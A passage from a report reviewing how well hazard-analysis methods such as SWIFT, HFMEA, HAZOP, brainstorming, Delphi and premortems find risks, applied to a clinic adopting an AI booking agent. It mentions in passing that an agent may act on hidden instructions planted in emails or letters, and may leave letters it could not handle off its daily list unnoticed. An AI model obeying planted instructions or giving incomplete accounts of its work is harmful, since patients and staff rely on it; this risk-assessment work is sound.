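Participants in the vending-machine experiment benefited from knowing how people use such machines. Anyone who has left change in a machine can predict that others will do the same, but few receptionists have seen an agent act on a stranger's hidden instructions. TAFEI also requires a complete list of the machine's states. That is feasible for a vending machine, but an AI agent may handle the same letter differently on two occasions.

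However, the students had no special knowledge of newspaper publishing, whereas a clinic's receptionist knows which patients share a phone and which referrers write illegible letters. The STRIDE scores may therefore understate how many domain hazards clinic staff would find and overstate how well they would do on hazards that require technical knowledge.

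## Repeat analyses and incident records as tests of the techniques

Studies of working services usually have no reference list of hazards to score against, unlike the vending-machine and newspaper experiments. So researchers have asked two groups to analyse the same service separately, or compared one group's list with recorded incidents. Either method can show that a list is incomplete.

### Two workshops on one service

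In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) compared SWIFT with HFMEA, a version of FMEA adapted for healthcare. They studied a London service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding if the dose is too high. Pharmacists in community clinics test each patient's blood every six to eight weeks and adjust the dose.

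Each workshop had five participants: three pharmacists, an administrative assistant and a software developer. None had used such a method before. The same experienced facilitators led both workshops on the same day, and both groups worked from the same seven-step map of the service. The SWIFT workshop took two hours and the HFMEA workshop six, including lunch.

| Step | Risks found by SWIFT group | Full match on HFMEA list | Risks found by HFMEA group | Full match on SWIFT list |
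|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain the patient list | 16 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Invite the patient | 7 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Schedule the appointment | 5 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Obtain recent medical history | 13 | 6 | 14 | 5 |
| Test the blood | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Decide the dose and the next visit | 10 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Conclude the appointment | 5 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Total | 61 | 17 | 72 | 16 |

The two counts of matches differ slightly because one group sometimes split a risk that the other recorded as one. Another 11 SWIFT risks and 14 HFMEA risks had a partial match. For example, the SWIFT group listed patients' transport needs, while the HFMEA group listed special requirements in general. Even if partial matches count in full, each group found fewer than half of the other's risks.

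The HFMEA group gave the highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to pursue. Five of these had only a partial match on the SWIFT list, and seven had none, including recording the wrong dose and failing to make sure that a patient understood a new dose. Counting partial matches, the SWIFT group found 42% of the gravest risks (5 of 12) and 42% of the others (25 of 60), so the figures do not suggest that SWIFT is especially poor at finding grave hazards. Still, a practice manager cannot assume that a short workshop will at least catch the worst hazards.

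The comparison also cannot show how much of the difference came from the method, because the groups contained different people and one had three times as long. In an earlier study by Shebl and colleagues, two teams from different hospitals in the same NHS trust both used FMEA to analyse the use of the same two antibiotics. According to Potts and colleagues, the teams mapped the process in similar ways but had few risks in common, and they rated the severity of those differently. Much of what a team lists therefore seems to depend on its members, which is the problem ICI had hoped HAZOP would solve.

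### Estimating how many risks both groups missed

Potts and colleagues estimated the total number of risks from the overlap between the lists, using capture-recapture, the ecologists' method for estimating animal populations. They counted each partial match as half. The overlap is then 22.5 from the SWIFT side (17 + 5.5) and 23 from the HFMEA side (16 + 7), or about 22.75. They used Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects the simpler version's tendency to give too high a total when the overlap is small:

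N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of risks on the two lists, m is the overlap and N is the estimated total. N is 62 × 73 ÷ 23.75 − 1, or about 190. Together the groups found about 110 different risks (61 + 72 − 23), or 58% of the estimated total. The SWIFT group found 32% and the HFMEA group 38%.

These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers treated partial matches. If only full matches count, the estimated total rises to about 258 and the groups' combined share falls to 45%. If partial matches count in full, the total is about 150 and the share is 69%. Matches were also difficult to judge, and when two of the researchers first compared the lists independently, their agreement was only moderate (kappa of 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

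The method assumes that the groups worked independently, which is doubtful because they shared facilitators. The facilitators had heard the SWIFT group's answers earlier that day. They tried not to let this affect the second workshop, but they may have steered the HFMEA group towards some of the same risks. That would increase the overlap and make the estimated total too low.

Differences in how easy hazards are to find have the same effect, which can be large. Suppose a service has 50 obvious hazards, each of which has an 80% chance of being found by each of two groups, and 50 obscure ones with a 10% chance. Each group will find about 45 hazards, and about 32.5 will be on both lists. The simple formula gives a total of 62 (45 × 45 ÷ 32.5). Together the groups would have found about 58% of the hazards, but the formula would suggest they had found over 90%.

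Both groups also worked from the same map, so a hazard outside its seven steps had little chance of appearing on either list. The formula cannot count hazards that neither group was able to find, so 190 is at best an estimate of the hazards in the part of the service the map covers.

Other errors could make the estimate too high. If SWIFT and HFMEA draw attention to different kinds of risk, their lists will overlap less than they would by chance. The lists may also include false risks, since nobody checked that every risk on them was real. For the service as a whole, though, 190 is probably too low, because other evidence had already revealed serious problems outside the map.

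If a clinic used this method to check its own analysis of an AI agent, a small overlap between two lists of hazards would be a good reason to keep looking, but a large overlap would be only weak evidence that the lists were nearly complete, especially if everyone involved had the same background.

### Hazards outside the map

Before the workshops, researchers and staff had investigated past incidents at the warfarin service, interviewed staff and observed the work. They had identified communication with other health services, particularly family doctors, as a key problem, but both workshops' lists largely omitted it. The map covered only the work the service directly controlled, but the most serious risks arose when patients moved between organisations.

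Other hazards were missing because they did not belong to any one step. Neither group mentioned hygiene, needle safety or possible differences between the electronic record and the paper record that patients carried. The workshops also largely ignored how blood-testing machines were chosen and checked, although the service's governance board had spent considerable time on this. The HFMEA group discussed patients' understanding of their treatment, but set most of this aside because it did not fit the process.

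Potts and colleagues point out that neither technique prevents a team from including other organisations. They recommend "fuzzy boundaries", where a team records any problem that seems out of scope and regularly reviews whether to change the scope.

Chemical engineers have had the same difficulty. *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) followed a Danish chemical unit from design to start-up. In the last days of testing, a simple check of the analysis's boundary revealed that one fault in the control computer could open a valve at the bottom of the main vessel and release boiling methanol. The team had noticed the problem once before, but had written an ambiguous note and only partly fixed it. Taylor and colleagues concluded that anyone who sets the boundary of an analysis should ask which hazards it leaves out and why.

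A diagram can also leave out part of the system that should be inside the boundary. Wu and Lind (2017), in *Combining empirical knowledge and first principles qualitative and quantitative models in HAZOP*, list 17 ways a HAZOP can miss a hazard, many with examples from American accident investigations. Before one release of oleum, a highly corrosive acid, the plant's diagram did not show an emergency power supply, and the team lacked information about the danger of using it to transfer the acid.

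When a clinic buys an AI agent, the boundary falls inside the agent, because the supplier still controls the model. The seven-step drawing of the referral process omits the supplier's part, the company that delivers the texts, and the hospital that writes the letters and may start using its own AI to write them.

Some of the resulting hazards come from what the supplier and the clinic assume about each other. The supplier may assume that a receptionist checks every booking against the letter, while the clinic assumes that the agent's daily list includes everything it could not handle. An urgent referral could then be lost even though both did what they intended.

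The manager cannot inspect the supplier's work, but can mark on the drawing everything that crosses the boundary, including letters, model updates, texts and patients' data. For each one, the manager can ask who can change it and how the clinic would find out. This takes no training in machine learning, although the supplier may have to provide the answers. If the supplier will not say whether it announces model changes, the manager has found a hazard.

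### Incidents that two hospital teams did not list

Shebl and colleagues later compared their two FMEA teams' work on antibiotics with the hospitals' incident reports. They found 22 relevant incidents from January 2006 to January 2009. The teams had listed failures of the same type as 13 of them (59%). Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses, the most commonly reported type of incident, and two were prescriptions for the wrong route (the way the drug enters the body).

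The hospitals had already recorded these incidents when the teams did their analysis in 2009, so the comparison did not test whether the teams could predict future incidents. The teams missed the most common type of incident in their own hospitals' records. Shebl and colleagues do not explain why, but one possibility is that people pay more attention to things done wrongly than to things not done, as in the hospital study that Lee and colleagues cite. The HAZOP guideword "no" might have helped, because applying it to the step "give the antibiotic" immediately produces "no antibiotic". A clinic could ask, for every step its agent performs, what would happen if the agent did nothing and nobody noticed.

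The 59% is a rough figure because it is based on only 22 incidents, and the true share could easily be 40% or 75%. Incident reports are also a poor reference list because they can omit most of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which a hospital's reporting system recorded only about 6% of the harmful events that researchers found by reviewing patients' notes. The teams may have listed other failures that occurred but went unreported, or missed many of them.

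A second reader can also find gaps. Shebl and colleagues sent the teams' results to 56 staff who had been invited to join the teams but hadn't. Only three replied, all consultants. One immediately pointed out that the teams had left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age.

Shebl and colleagues suggest giving teams incident reports and audits to supplement their own experience. A clinic with a new agent has no incident reports of its own, but it could use the public databases or run a trial in which staff check every letter against the agent's bookings and record the agent's errors.

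### How complete is a HAZOP?

The process industry has used HAZOP for much longer than hospitals have used FMEA, but few studies have measured HAZOP's completeness, and most of them are old. *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017) reviews later work and concludes that neither HAZOP nor FMEA guarantees completeness. It calls hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment.

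*On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, a Finnish dissertation by Suokas, tested HAZOP and a method for analysing manual work. It compared independent analyses of the same system with one another, with the results of other methods and with real accidents. The analyses produced much useful information but also had clear omissions. Suokas partly attributes these to the methods' reliance on rules of thumb for finding hazards, which cannot guarantee that an analyst will find every one.

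In *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a data bank. They judged which contributing causes HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods would have identified.

| Type of cause | Share the methods would have identified |
|---|---|
| Physical | 66% |
| Human | 49% |
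| Management and information | 33% |
| All | 55% |

The researchers judged what a team would have found, without anyone carrying out the analyses. They already knew what had gone wrong, so hindsight may have made the scores too generous. The order of the scores is more informative than the exact figures. Among the hardest causes to identify were design errors and operators' misunderstandings of the plant's state. An AI agent in an office has few physical hazards and many involving information, such as a receptionist wrongly believing that the daily list is complete. If the pattern carries over, these techniques would be weakest on the kind of hazard that matters most to the clinic.

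Taylor and colleagues reached a much higher figure, estimating that several kinds of analysis on paper had found about 90% of the unit's hazards. The other 10%, around 20 hazards, were found only when people inspected and started the real plant. One drain, for example, would have sprayed hot water onto a nearby pipe and splashed the operator. The team included risk analysis specialists and the engineer who designed the unit. The estimate also assumes that no hazards were left to find after the plant started, but years of operation would probably have revealed more.

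HAZOP alone would not have achieved this. It led to 12 changes to the unit. The team made 23 more after going through the operating procedure step by step and asking what would happen if the operator acted too early, too late or on the wrong object. The HAZOP missed the need for these changes partly because nobody had written the procedure yet. A clinic that analyses an agent before deciding how staff will work with it is likely to miss hazards for the same reason.

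One of their results suggests that a printed list of possible causes can help a HAZOP team find more disturbances. In an earlier HAZOP of similar equipment, the team recorded nine possible disturbances and made two changes. In the later one, it used forms with such a list, recorded 19 disturbances and made 12 changes. The team also had more practice by then, which may explain some of the increase, but Taylor and colleagues thought the list was particularly helpful late in a long session, when people were running out of ideas and patience. A similar list for AI could make HAZOP's guidewords more useful to non-specialists such as clinic staff.

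### Repeating the analysis after something changes

Companies often repeat a HAZOP every few years. *HAZOP Revalidation and Focus on Major Accident Hazards* (Kenny, 2019) reports that repeat studies of ExxonMobil's refinery units found fewer medium and high risks each time. Kenny, who works for the company, says this is because earlier studies found the serious risks and the company dealt with them. That is plausible, but a team that repeats the same technique may also miss the same hazards.

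ExxonMobil's experience shows that new information can reveal what another full HAZOP might not. The team reviewed what had changed for one unit since its previous HAZOP and found that an important alarm for tower overfilling had gone off 14 times. The previous HAZOP had not allowed for the number of unplanned shutdowns, each followed by a risky restart. Correcting this raised the estimated likelihood of an overflow about tenfold, and the unit had eight similar towers. The previous HAZOP had identified the hazard, but its risk estimate was out of date.

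A clinic with an AI agent would probably benefit less from repeating the whole workshop every year than from a short review whenever the supplier changes the model, the manager gives the agent a new tool, or staff start correcting its bookings more often. The clinic would need to record those corrections, because the agent does not count them automatically.

Separate teams can also disagree about the same process. *PHAs at Identical Plants* (Schmidt and Herbig, 2019), a conference paper from a safety consultancy, compared HAZOPs of two processes, each of which ran at several sites. A hazard was as likely to appear in only one site's study as in all of them. Differences between the sites may have justified some of this disagreement, but the result suggests that clinics using the same agent could easily check their hazard lists by exchanging them.

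### Is an incomplete workshop still worthwhile?

Potts and colleagues argue that discussing risks as a team may improve safety as much as the resulting list does. Shebl and colleagues also see value in bringing different professions together, but they reject FMEA's multiplied scores and say that a team can get this benefit without a formal FMEA. Taylor and colleagues found that group sessions taught participants about the plant and led to conversations the project needed anyway.

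All ten participants in the warfarin workshops thought the hazards they had identified were realistic. Four of the five people in the HFMEA group said the workshop had changed their understanding of the risks in their work, but only one of the five in the SWIFT group did.

These are reasonable grounds for holding a workshop, but none of the three studies measured whether the discussion prevented any harm. Workshops may also create false confidence. Nine of the ten participants believed that their workshop had identified the most serious hazards, although both lists largely omitted the communication problems between services. Potts and colleagues warn that a structured method can make people trust its results too much.

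The benefit of discussion also depends on what the participants know. A pharmacist can tell a software developer how patients misunderstand their doses, and the developer can explain why the record will not accept a correction. A receptionist and a practice manager can share what they know about patients and referrers, but they probably can't tell each other how AI agents fail.

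## Studies of facilitated groups and expert elicitation

A well-run meeting might draw out more of what a receptionist and a practice manager know, although they cannot teach each other how AI agents fail. Psychologists have compared ways of running such meetings since the 1950s. In most of their experiments, they counted ideas of any kind or scored probability estimates, and they very rarely asked a group to find hazards.

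### Groups compared with people working alone

Brainstorming owes much of its popularity to a 1957 book by Alex Osborn, who claimed that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. To test this, researchers ask, say, four people to brainstorm together and another four to work separately. They merge the four separate lists, counting repeated ideas once, and compare the total with the group's. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. People working alone produced more ideas in 18 of them. The other four, all with groups of two, found no difference.

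Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments to find out why. In the first, 48 German schoolboys had 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign workers. Groups of four averaged 28 different ideas, while four boys working separately averaged 74 between them. Whether the boys worked together or alone accounted for 83% of the variance in the number of ideas. The boys working separately also had more good ideas (9.5 against 2.5), meaning ideas with a top rating for originality or feasibility and a high rating for the other. Their ideas were no better on average, so they had more good ideas because they had more ideas in total.

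The exact ratio is unreliable because each condition had only three groups, but the direction is well established. Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991) combined the earlier experiments statistically in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* and found that groups did worse on both quantity and quality. The loss was greater in larger groups, when an experimenter was present, and when people spoke their ideas instead of writing them.

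One possible cause of the gap between groups and individuals is that people in a group leave the work to others. The schoolboys produced more ideas when told that someone would assess each of them individually, but this accounted for only 8% of the variance. Another possible cause is fear of being judged. Students working alone had fewer ideas when they expected judges or fellow students to evaluate them, but a further experiment gave little sign that this fear explained the gap.

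The remaining possible explanation was that people had to wait their turn to speak. To test this, Diehl and Stroebe put students in separate rooms with lights that showed when somebody else was talking, and told some of them to speak only when all the lights were off.

| How the four students worked | Average number of different ideas |
|---|---|
| Together in one room | 56 |
| In separate rooms, taking turns and hearing each other | 38 |
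| In separate rooms, taking turns without hearing each other | 46 |
| In separate rooms, speaking whenever they liked | 103 |
| Alone, with no lights | 106 |

Having to wait cut the number of ideas by more than half, even for students who could not hear anybody else. Lack of time does not explain this, because the ordinary groups talked for only 73% of the session. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in mind at once, and that holding them while they wait stops them from thinking of more. In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx later simulated the waiting at computer terminals to study how it might disrupt thinking. *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups*, a review of three decades of this research, also treats turn-taking as the major cause.

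A clinic could easily apply this result by having staff write down hazards separately before they meet, but it should still hold the discussion afterwards. The students in the last experiment all knew roughly the same things about its topic, unemployment, so they lost little by not hearing each other. A clinic's staff know different things, and some hazards become apparent only when people combine what they know.

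### What a facilitator adds

A facilitator can make up for much of what people lose by brainstorming in a group instead of alone. Offner and colleagues (1996) found that brainstorming groups with a facilitator outperformed groups without one and did about as well as the pooled ideas of people working alone. Writing the ideas on a flip chart had no effect, and regular pauses had no important effect.

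That may be close to the most a facilitator can achieve. In a later review of research on idea-generating groups, Stroebe and Diehl concluded that even the most successful remedies had only raised group members to the level they would have reached alone. They also describe an "illusion of group effectivity", which helps to explain why people still believe in group discussion. Nearly all the participants in the warfarin workshops thought they had found the most serious hazards, and they may have had a similar illusion.

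Less evidence comes from real hazard analyses. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) examined 16 HAZOPs of similar oil and gas facilities in Indonesia. It compared the safeguards each team recorded, such as alarms and pressure relief valves, with those shown on the plant's engineering diagrams. Completeness varied significantly with the facilitator's experience and with how consistently the team applied the method. Repeat studies of the same facilities also tended to be more complete.

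This is a form of recall, with the diagram as the reference list. But the study scored safeguards, not hazards, and safeguards are much easier to find because they are already on the diagram in front of the team. An experienced facilitator makes sure the team goes through the whole diagram. At the clinic, such a facilitator would notice that nobody had discussed the reminders at step 6, but would not find a hidden instruction in an email this way, because it isn't on any diagram. Facilitators were also not assigned to facilities at random, so experienced facilitators may also have had better-prepared teams.

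### Writing first and voting last

The nominal group technique builds separate work into the meeting. (Researchers also call the pooled lists of people who never meet a "nominal group", which is a different thing.) At the clinic it would have four steps:

1. **Write.** The facilitator asks a question, such as "How could the agent harm a patient?", and everyone writes answers in silence for ten minutes or so.
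2. **Collect.** Each person in turn reads out one item, and the facilitator records it without comment. They go round the table until the lists are empty.
3. **Clarify.** The group discusses each item to make sure that everyone understands it, and merges duplicates.
4. **Vote.** Each person privately ranks the most important items, and the facilitator adds up the rankings.

In the nominal group technique, people write down their ideas before taking turns to share them, so they don't lose them while they wait. Van de Ven and Delbecq (1974), in *The Effectiveness of Nominal, Delphi, and Interacting Group Decision Making Processes*, tested the technique with 60 groups asked to describe the job of a supervisor in student housing. Groups using it produced more ideas than groups that held an ordinary discussion.

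The vote is riskier for hazards than for job descriptions. If only one of five staff members has read about hidden instructions, that hazard may get a single vote and drop off the list. The clinic should use the vote to decide which hazards to deal with first, and keep every item on the list unless someone has shown it to be impossible.

### Estimating probabilities

The Delphi method does not require a meeting. A coordinator sends each participant the same questionnaire, collects the answers, and returns a summary that includes participants' reasons but not their names. Participants then revise their answers, usually over two or three rounds. Because the answers are anonymous, a receptionist can disagree with the practice manager without either of them knowing it. The coordinator can begin with an open question, which produces a list, but researchers more often use Delphi to obtain ratings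 or forecasts.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines private estimates with discussion. The clinic could use it to estimate in how many of the next 1,000 referrals the agent will pick the wrong patient's record.

- **Investigate.** Five staff look into the question separately. Each writes down a lowest plausible figure, a highest and a best guess. The best guesses are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 30.
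- **Discuss.** The facilitator shows everyone the figures without names and asks what could explain the 30. It emerges that the clinic has dozens of patients who share a name, and that many letters leave out the date of birth.
- **Estimate.** Everyone privately makes a second estimate. The new best guesses are 10, 10, 15, 15 and 20.
- **Aggregate.** The facilitator takes the average, which has risen from 7.2 to 14. Nobody has to agree to it.

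Both methods have done reasonably well in tests of accuracy. In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed the experiments and found that Delphi groups did better than simply pooling individuals' answers in 12 of 16 studies and worse in two. They found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures. The developers of IDEA have tested it mainly on forecasts of world events and on quantities they could check later.

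These tests provide little evidence about whether a group will produce a complete list of hazards. Averaging works for probabilities because one person's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate, but it cannot add a hazard that nobody mentioned. The clinic could estimate 14 mismatched records only because somebody thought to ask about them.

### What 272 AI risk experts produced

The largest use of Delphi on AI hazards shows the same limit, even though every participant was a specialist. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts received a fixed list of 24 kinds of risk from Slattery and colleagues' repository. Each expert rated only the kinds they knew about, so the number of raters per kind ranged from 34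 to 163.

For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Before the second and third rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings and the anonymous reasons behind them.

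The experts judged that, without new safeguards from organisations and governments, 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The average estimate was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false or misleading information. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%. The experts rated AI users and members of the public as the most vulnerable, and gave governments and developers of general-purpose AI most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks.

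Saeri and colleagues point out that their participants were specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. People worried about AI may also have been more willing to take part. The ratings are therefore good evidence of what these experts believe, but they may not accurately predict how often such harms will occur.

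The rankings would help a clinic only a little. Overreliance and unsafe use of AI, which matters a great deal to a deployer, came 20th of the 24 risks for expected severity. It came eighth when the experts chose the three risks that most concerned them. They also rated healthcare as highly vulnerable to overreliance, loss of privacy and discrimination. A practice manager who read this could decide to examine how staff check the agent's work, but would not learn from it that the daily list might leave out a letter the agent could not open.

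The experts' ratings could not add a risk to the list of 24, but their written comments revealed a gap in the study's design. One of the risks concerned the welfare of AI systems, and the severity scale had no category for harm to an AI system. The experts struggled to rate this risk, and Saeri and colleagues left its ratings out of their main figures. A group that rates a given list should therefore have space to say what is missing or badly framed, and somebody has to revise the list afterwards.

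### The premortem and the 30% claim

In a premortem, people imagine that a plan has failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein described the method for managers in *Performing a project premortem* (Harvard Business Review, 2007), and Collins sets out the steps in *The premortem*. The leader explains the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone writes down every reason they can think of, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason each until all the reasons have been read, and the leader uses them to strengthen the plan. At the clinic, the manager might say, "It is next June, and we have switched the agent off because it harmed a patient. What happened?"

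In a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, participants who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than those who considered that it might happen. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington did not assess the quality of the reasons. As Collins points out, the experiment did not show what Klein's article credits it with showing, that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. Someone who would have listed ten hazards might list 13, but the experiment does not show whether the extra three would be real.

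Later tests of the premortem have mostly measured confidence in a plan. Collins describes an experiment by Veinott and colleagues (2010) in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, also found a fall in confidence among students who assessed a university's response to a security breach. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the premortem alone or in a group made no significant difference to confidence. Lower confidence may be useful to a manager about to sign a contract, but the manager cannot tell from it which hazard to worry about.

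*How to Catch a Black Swan* (Gallop, 2018) reports the experiment closest to hazard identification, which Collins also describes. Teams of four to six, drawn from 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. A panel of senior academics scored each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique the team had used. Teams using a premortem found significantly more risks that scored well on both than teams using ordinary brainstorming. The plan came from a real project, and the premortem teams were also better at finding the unexpected problems that had arisen in it.

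This is good evidence that the wording of the question matters, but the participants were engineers who already knew how equipment fails. The premortem encouraged them to use or voice that knowledge. With the same prompt, clinic staff would probably list more hazards of the kinds they already understand, such as texts sent to an old number, and might give vague answers like "it got hacked" for everything else.

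*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies, with 2,345 participants in total, in which people predicted sports results or set themselves goals, then explained an imagined failure. The exercise reduced overconfidence but made people more likely to blame things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. Staff at a clinic might similarly blame the supplier and overlook the receptionist who had stopped reading the drafts. The leader can counter this by asking for at least one reason that involves the clinic's own decisions.

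Premortems seem practical. EFCOG, a group of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, reviewed almost eight years of use and reported that in about half a day, teams identified up to 60 risks and planned how to handle them. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023), ten teams found an average of 17.8 reasons each why their video game might fail. Many of these concerned the game's complexity, but few teams simplified their plans.

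### When more people help

The value of an extra person depends on why the others missed the hazard. If each person has a probability p of noticing it, and they work independently, the probability that at least one of n people notices it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here 1 − p is the chance that one person misses the hazard, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n people miss it. The table uses two values of p, roughly the rates at which construction workers recognised gravity hazards (0.6) and chemical and radiation hazards (0.08).

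| People | Chance that someone notices, p = 0.6 | Chance that someone notices, p = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 8% |
| 5 | 99% | 34% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 57% |
| 28 | Almost 100% | 90% |

Five colleagues are almost certain to find a hazard that most of them would notice alone. A clinic would need 28 people to have a 90% chance of finding the harder hazard, and it may not employ that many.

Even the 34% is probably too high, because colleagues are not independent. Suppose that in one clinic out of five, the staff have heard of hidden instructions, and each of them has a 0.4 chance of thinking of the hazard. In the other four clinics, nobody has heard of them and the chance is zero. The average is still 0.08, but a group of five at a randomly chosen clinic will find the hazard only 18% of the time (0.2 × (1 − 0.6⁵)), and adding more colleagues can't raise this above 20%. Adding non-specialists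 helps when some of them overlook a hazard they know about, but not when none of them knows about it.

The formula also assumes that everyone reports the hazards they notice and that the group keeps them all on its list. A group that relies only on discussion, or that votes minority concerns off the list, will do worse than the formula predicts.

### Adding a technical adviser

Now suppose the clinic invites one person who understands AI agents and has a 70% chance of thinking of hidden instructions. In the four out of five clinics where nobody has heard of hidden instructions, the chance of finding the hazard rises from zero to 70%. Adding a sixth receptionist instead would leave it at zero. The 70% figure is only an assumption, and a specialist can overlook hazards too.

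An adviser could also help identify hazards that require both kinds of knowledge, such as the easily missed mention of chest pain in a message about parking. The adviser could also remove implausible hazards, which the novices in Stanton and Baber's study tended to keep.

Staff may defer to the adviser. Diehl and Stroebe describe a 1969 experiment by Collaros and Anderson, who told members of some brainstorming groups that one or all of the others had experience of such groups. People had the most ideas when they heard nothing about experts and the fewest when they believed that everyone else was an expert. Those who believed experts were present also reported feeling more inhibited. A receptionist might think the shared phone too trivial to mention in front of an AI specialist, who would never think of it. Having staff write their lists before the adviser speaks would reduce this risk.

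None of these experiments measured what a technical adviser adds to a group of non-specialists looking for hazards. Offner and colleagues tested a facilitator, and everyone on Gallop's teams had relevant experience. Both warfarin workshops included a software developer, so there was no group without one for comparison. A fair test would replace one member of staff with the adviser instead of adding a sixth person, because any extra person, even another receptionist, might find hazards the others missed.

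## Experiments in which non-specialists looked for the hazards of AI

Other researchers have tested people on AI itself, so their results apply more directly to this question than those from building sites, vending machines or warfarin clinics. Depending on the study, participants imagined the harms an AI system might cause, judged a system from a written description, or tried to make a running system fail.

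Most of these studies count or rate the harms people named without comparing them with a reference list, so they can show that one group named more harms than another, but they rarely show what share of the hazards anyone found. Few concern AI agents, and none of the studies described below had staff examine a system that their own organisation was about to use.

### Imagining what could go wrong

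Members of the public can readily name harms from AI. *Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 295 people in the United States from a range of ages and ethnic groups. The survey described a system much like the chatbots of the time and a more capable one five to ten years in the future. Participants listed tasks that such systems could do and chose the one they thought AI would change most. They then described the harm that might follow if people misused the system or it had unintended effects. They also answered a separate question about the harm that might follow if the system performed badly.

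Fewer than 4% of participants answered either question by saying there would be no harm or that they could not think of any. The table gives the share who mentioned some of the more common harms.

| Harm | Asked about misuse or unintended effects | Asked about poor performance |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 12.9% | 23.7% |
| Manipulation of people | 12.9% | 1.0% |
| Misinformation | 12.5% | 10.8% |
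| Loss of privacy or data security | 10.5% | 3.1% |
| Incorrect output | 9.8% | 13.6% |
| Overreliance | 9.5% | 6.8% |

The same people, considering the same task, almost stopped mentioning manipulation when the question changed. A practice manager who asks staff only "What if the agent makes a mistake?" will probably hear little about privacy or abuse by outsiders.

Many of the answers describe a harm without explaining how the system would cause it. One participant wrote, "It could lead to serious injury or death." A clinic also needs to know the hazard behind the harm. A receptionist could easily say that a patient might go untreated, but the manager cannot do much to prevent this until someone suspects that the agent may leave unopened letters off its daily list. The survey asked about effects on people, though, so participants may have understood more about the causes than they wrote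 down.

Mun and colleagues compared the answers with a classification of AI's effects that experts had published in 2023. Participants raised some harms that the experts had left out or covered in less detail, such as loss of trust in institutions and slower progress in science. The experts discussed the environmental harm of AI and the treatment of the workers who label its training data, which participants mentioned less often. The comparison was informal and did not count how many harms the two lists shared. It also compared the combined answers of 295 people about many uses of AI with a single expert document. A person who considered only one use and did not mention electricity consumption may still have known about it.

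The exact percentages are also somewhat uncertain. Three researchers sorted about a quarter of the answers by hand, and the language model GPT-4 sorted the rest. Its choices matched the researchers' reasonably well but far from perfectly.

### Prompts and examples for people who build applications

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Farsight*, tested whether a tool could help people imagine more harms. Farsight works alongside the software people use to write instructions for an AI application. It displays news reports about related incidents, and a language model suggests ways people might use the application, who might be affected, and how it might harm them. Farsight's user can edit or add to these suggestions.

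The 42 participants worked at Google in roles such as software engineering, product management and linguistics. All had written instructions for language models, but they rated their experience with responsible AI at 2.55 out of 5 on average. They knew much more about AI than most clinic staff would, though few were specialists in its harms. In an earlier study of ten similar employees, none of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they usually thought about harm when writing instructions.

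The experiment had three main stages:

1. Participants spent up to ten minutes listing the possible harms of an AI feature that shortens emails.
2. They spent up to 25 minutes on a feature that detects toxic text. Fourteen people used Farsight, 14 used a simpler version of it, and 14 used a written guide. The guide combined Microsoft's method for anticipating harm with a list of 20 types of harm.
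3. They spent up to ten minutes without any aid, listing the harms of a feature that summarises articles.

People who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms on average in the third stage than in the first, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3.0 more; both gains were statistically significant. The average barely changed among those who had used the written guide (a fall of 0.1). Some participants also tried a second aid, and they finished with about four more harms with either version of Farsight than with the guide. This is weaker evidence about their own ability, because the totals included harms that the AI had written and participants had only accepted.

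The extra harms may not all have come from new hazards. For each harm, participants recorded who was affected and how, and Farsight's main diagram branches from uses to people to harms. Someone who learned this pattern could list an inaccurate summary as a harm to a student, then to a journalist, then to a patient. This would add three harms to the count, all from the same fault.

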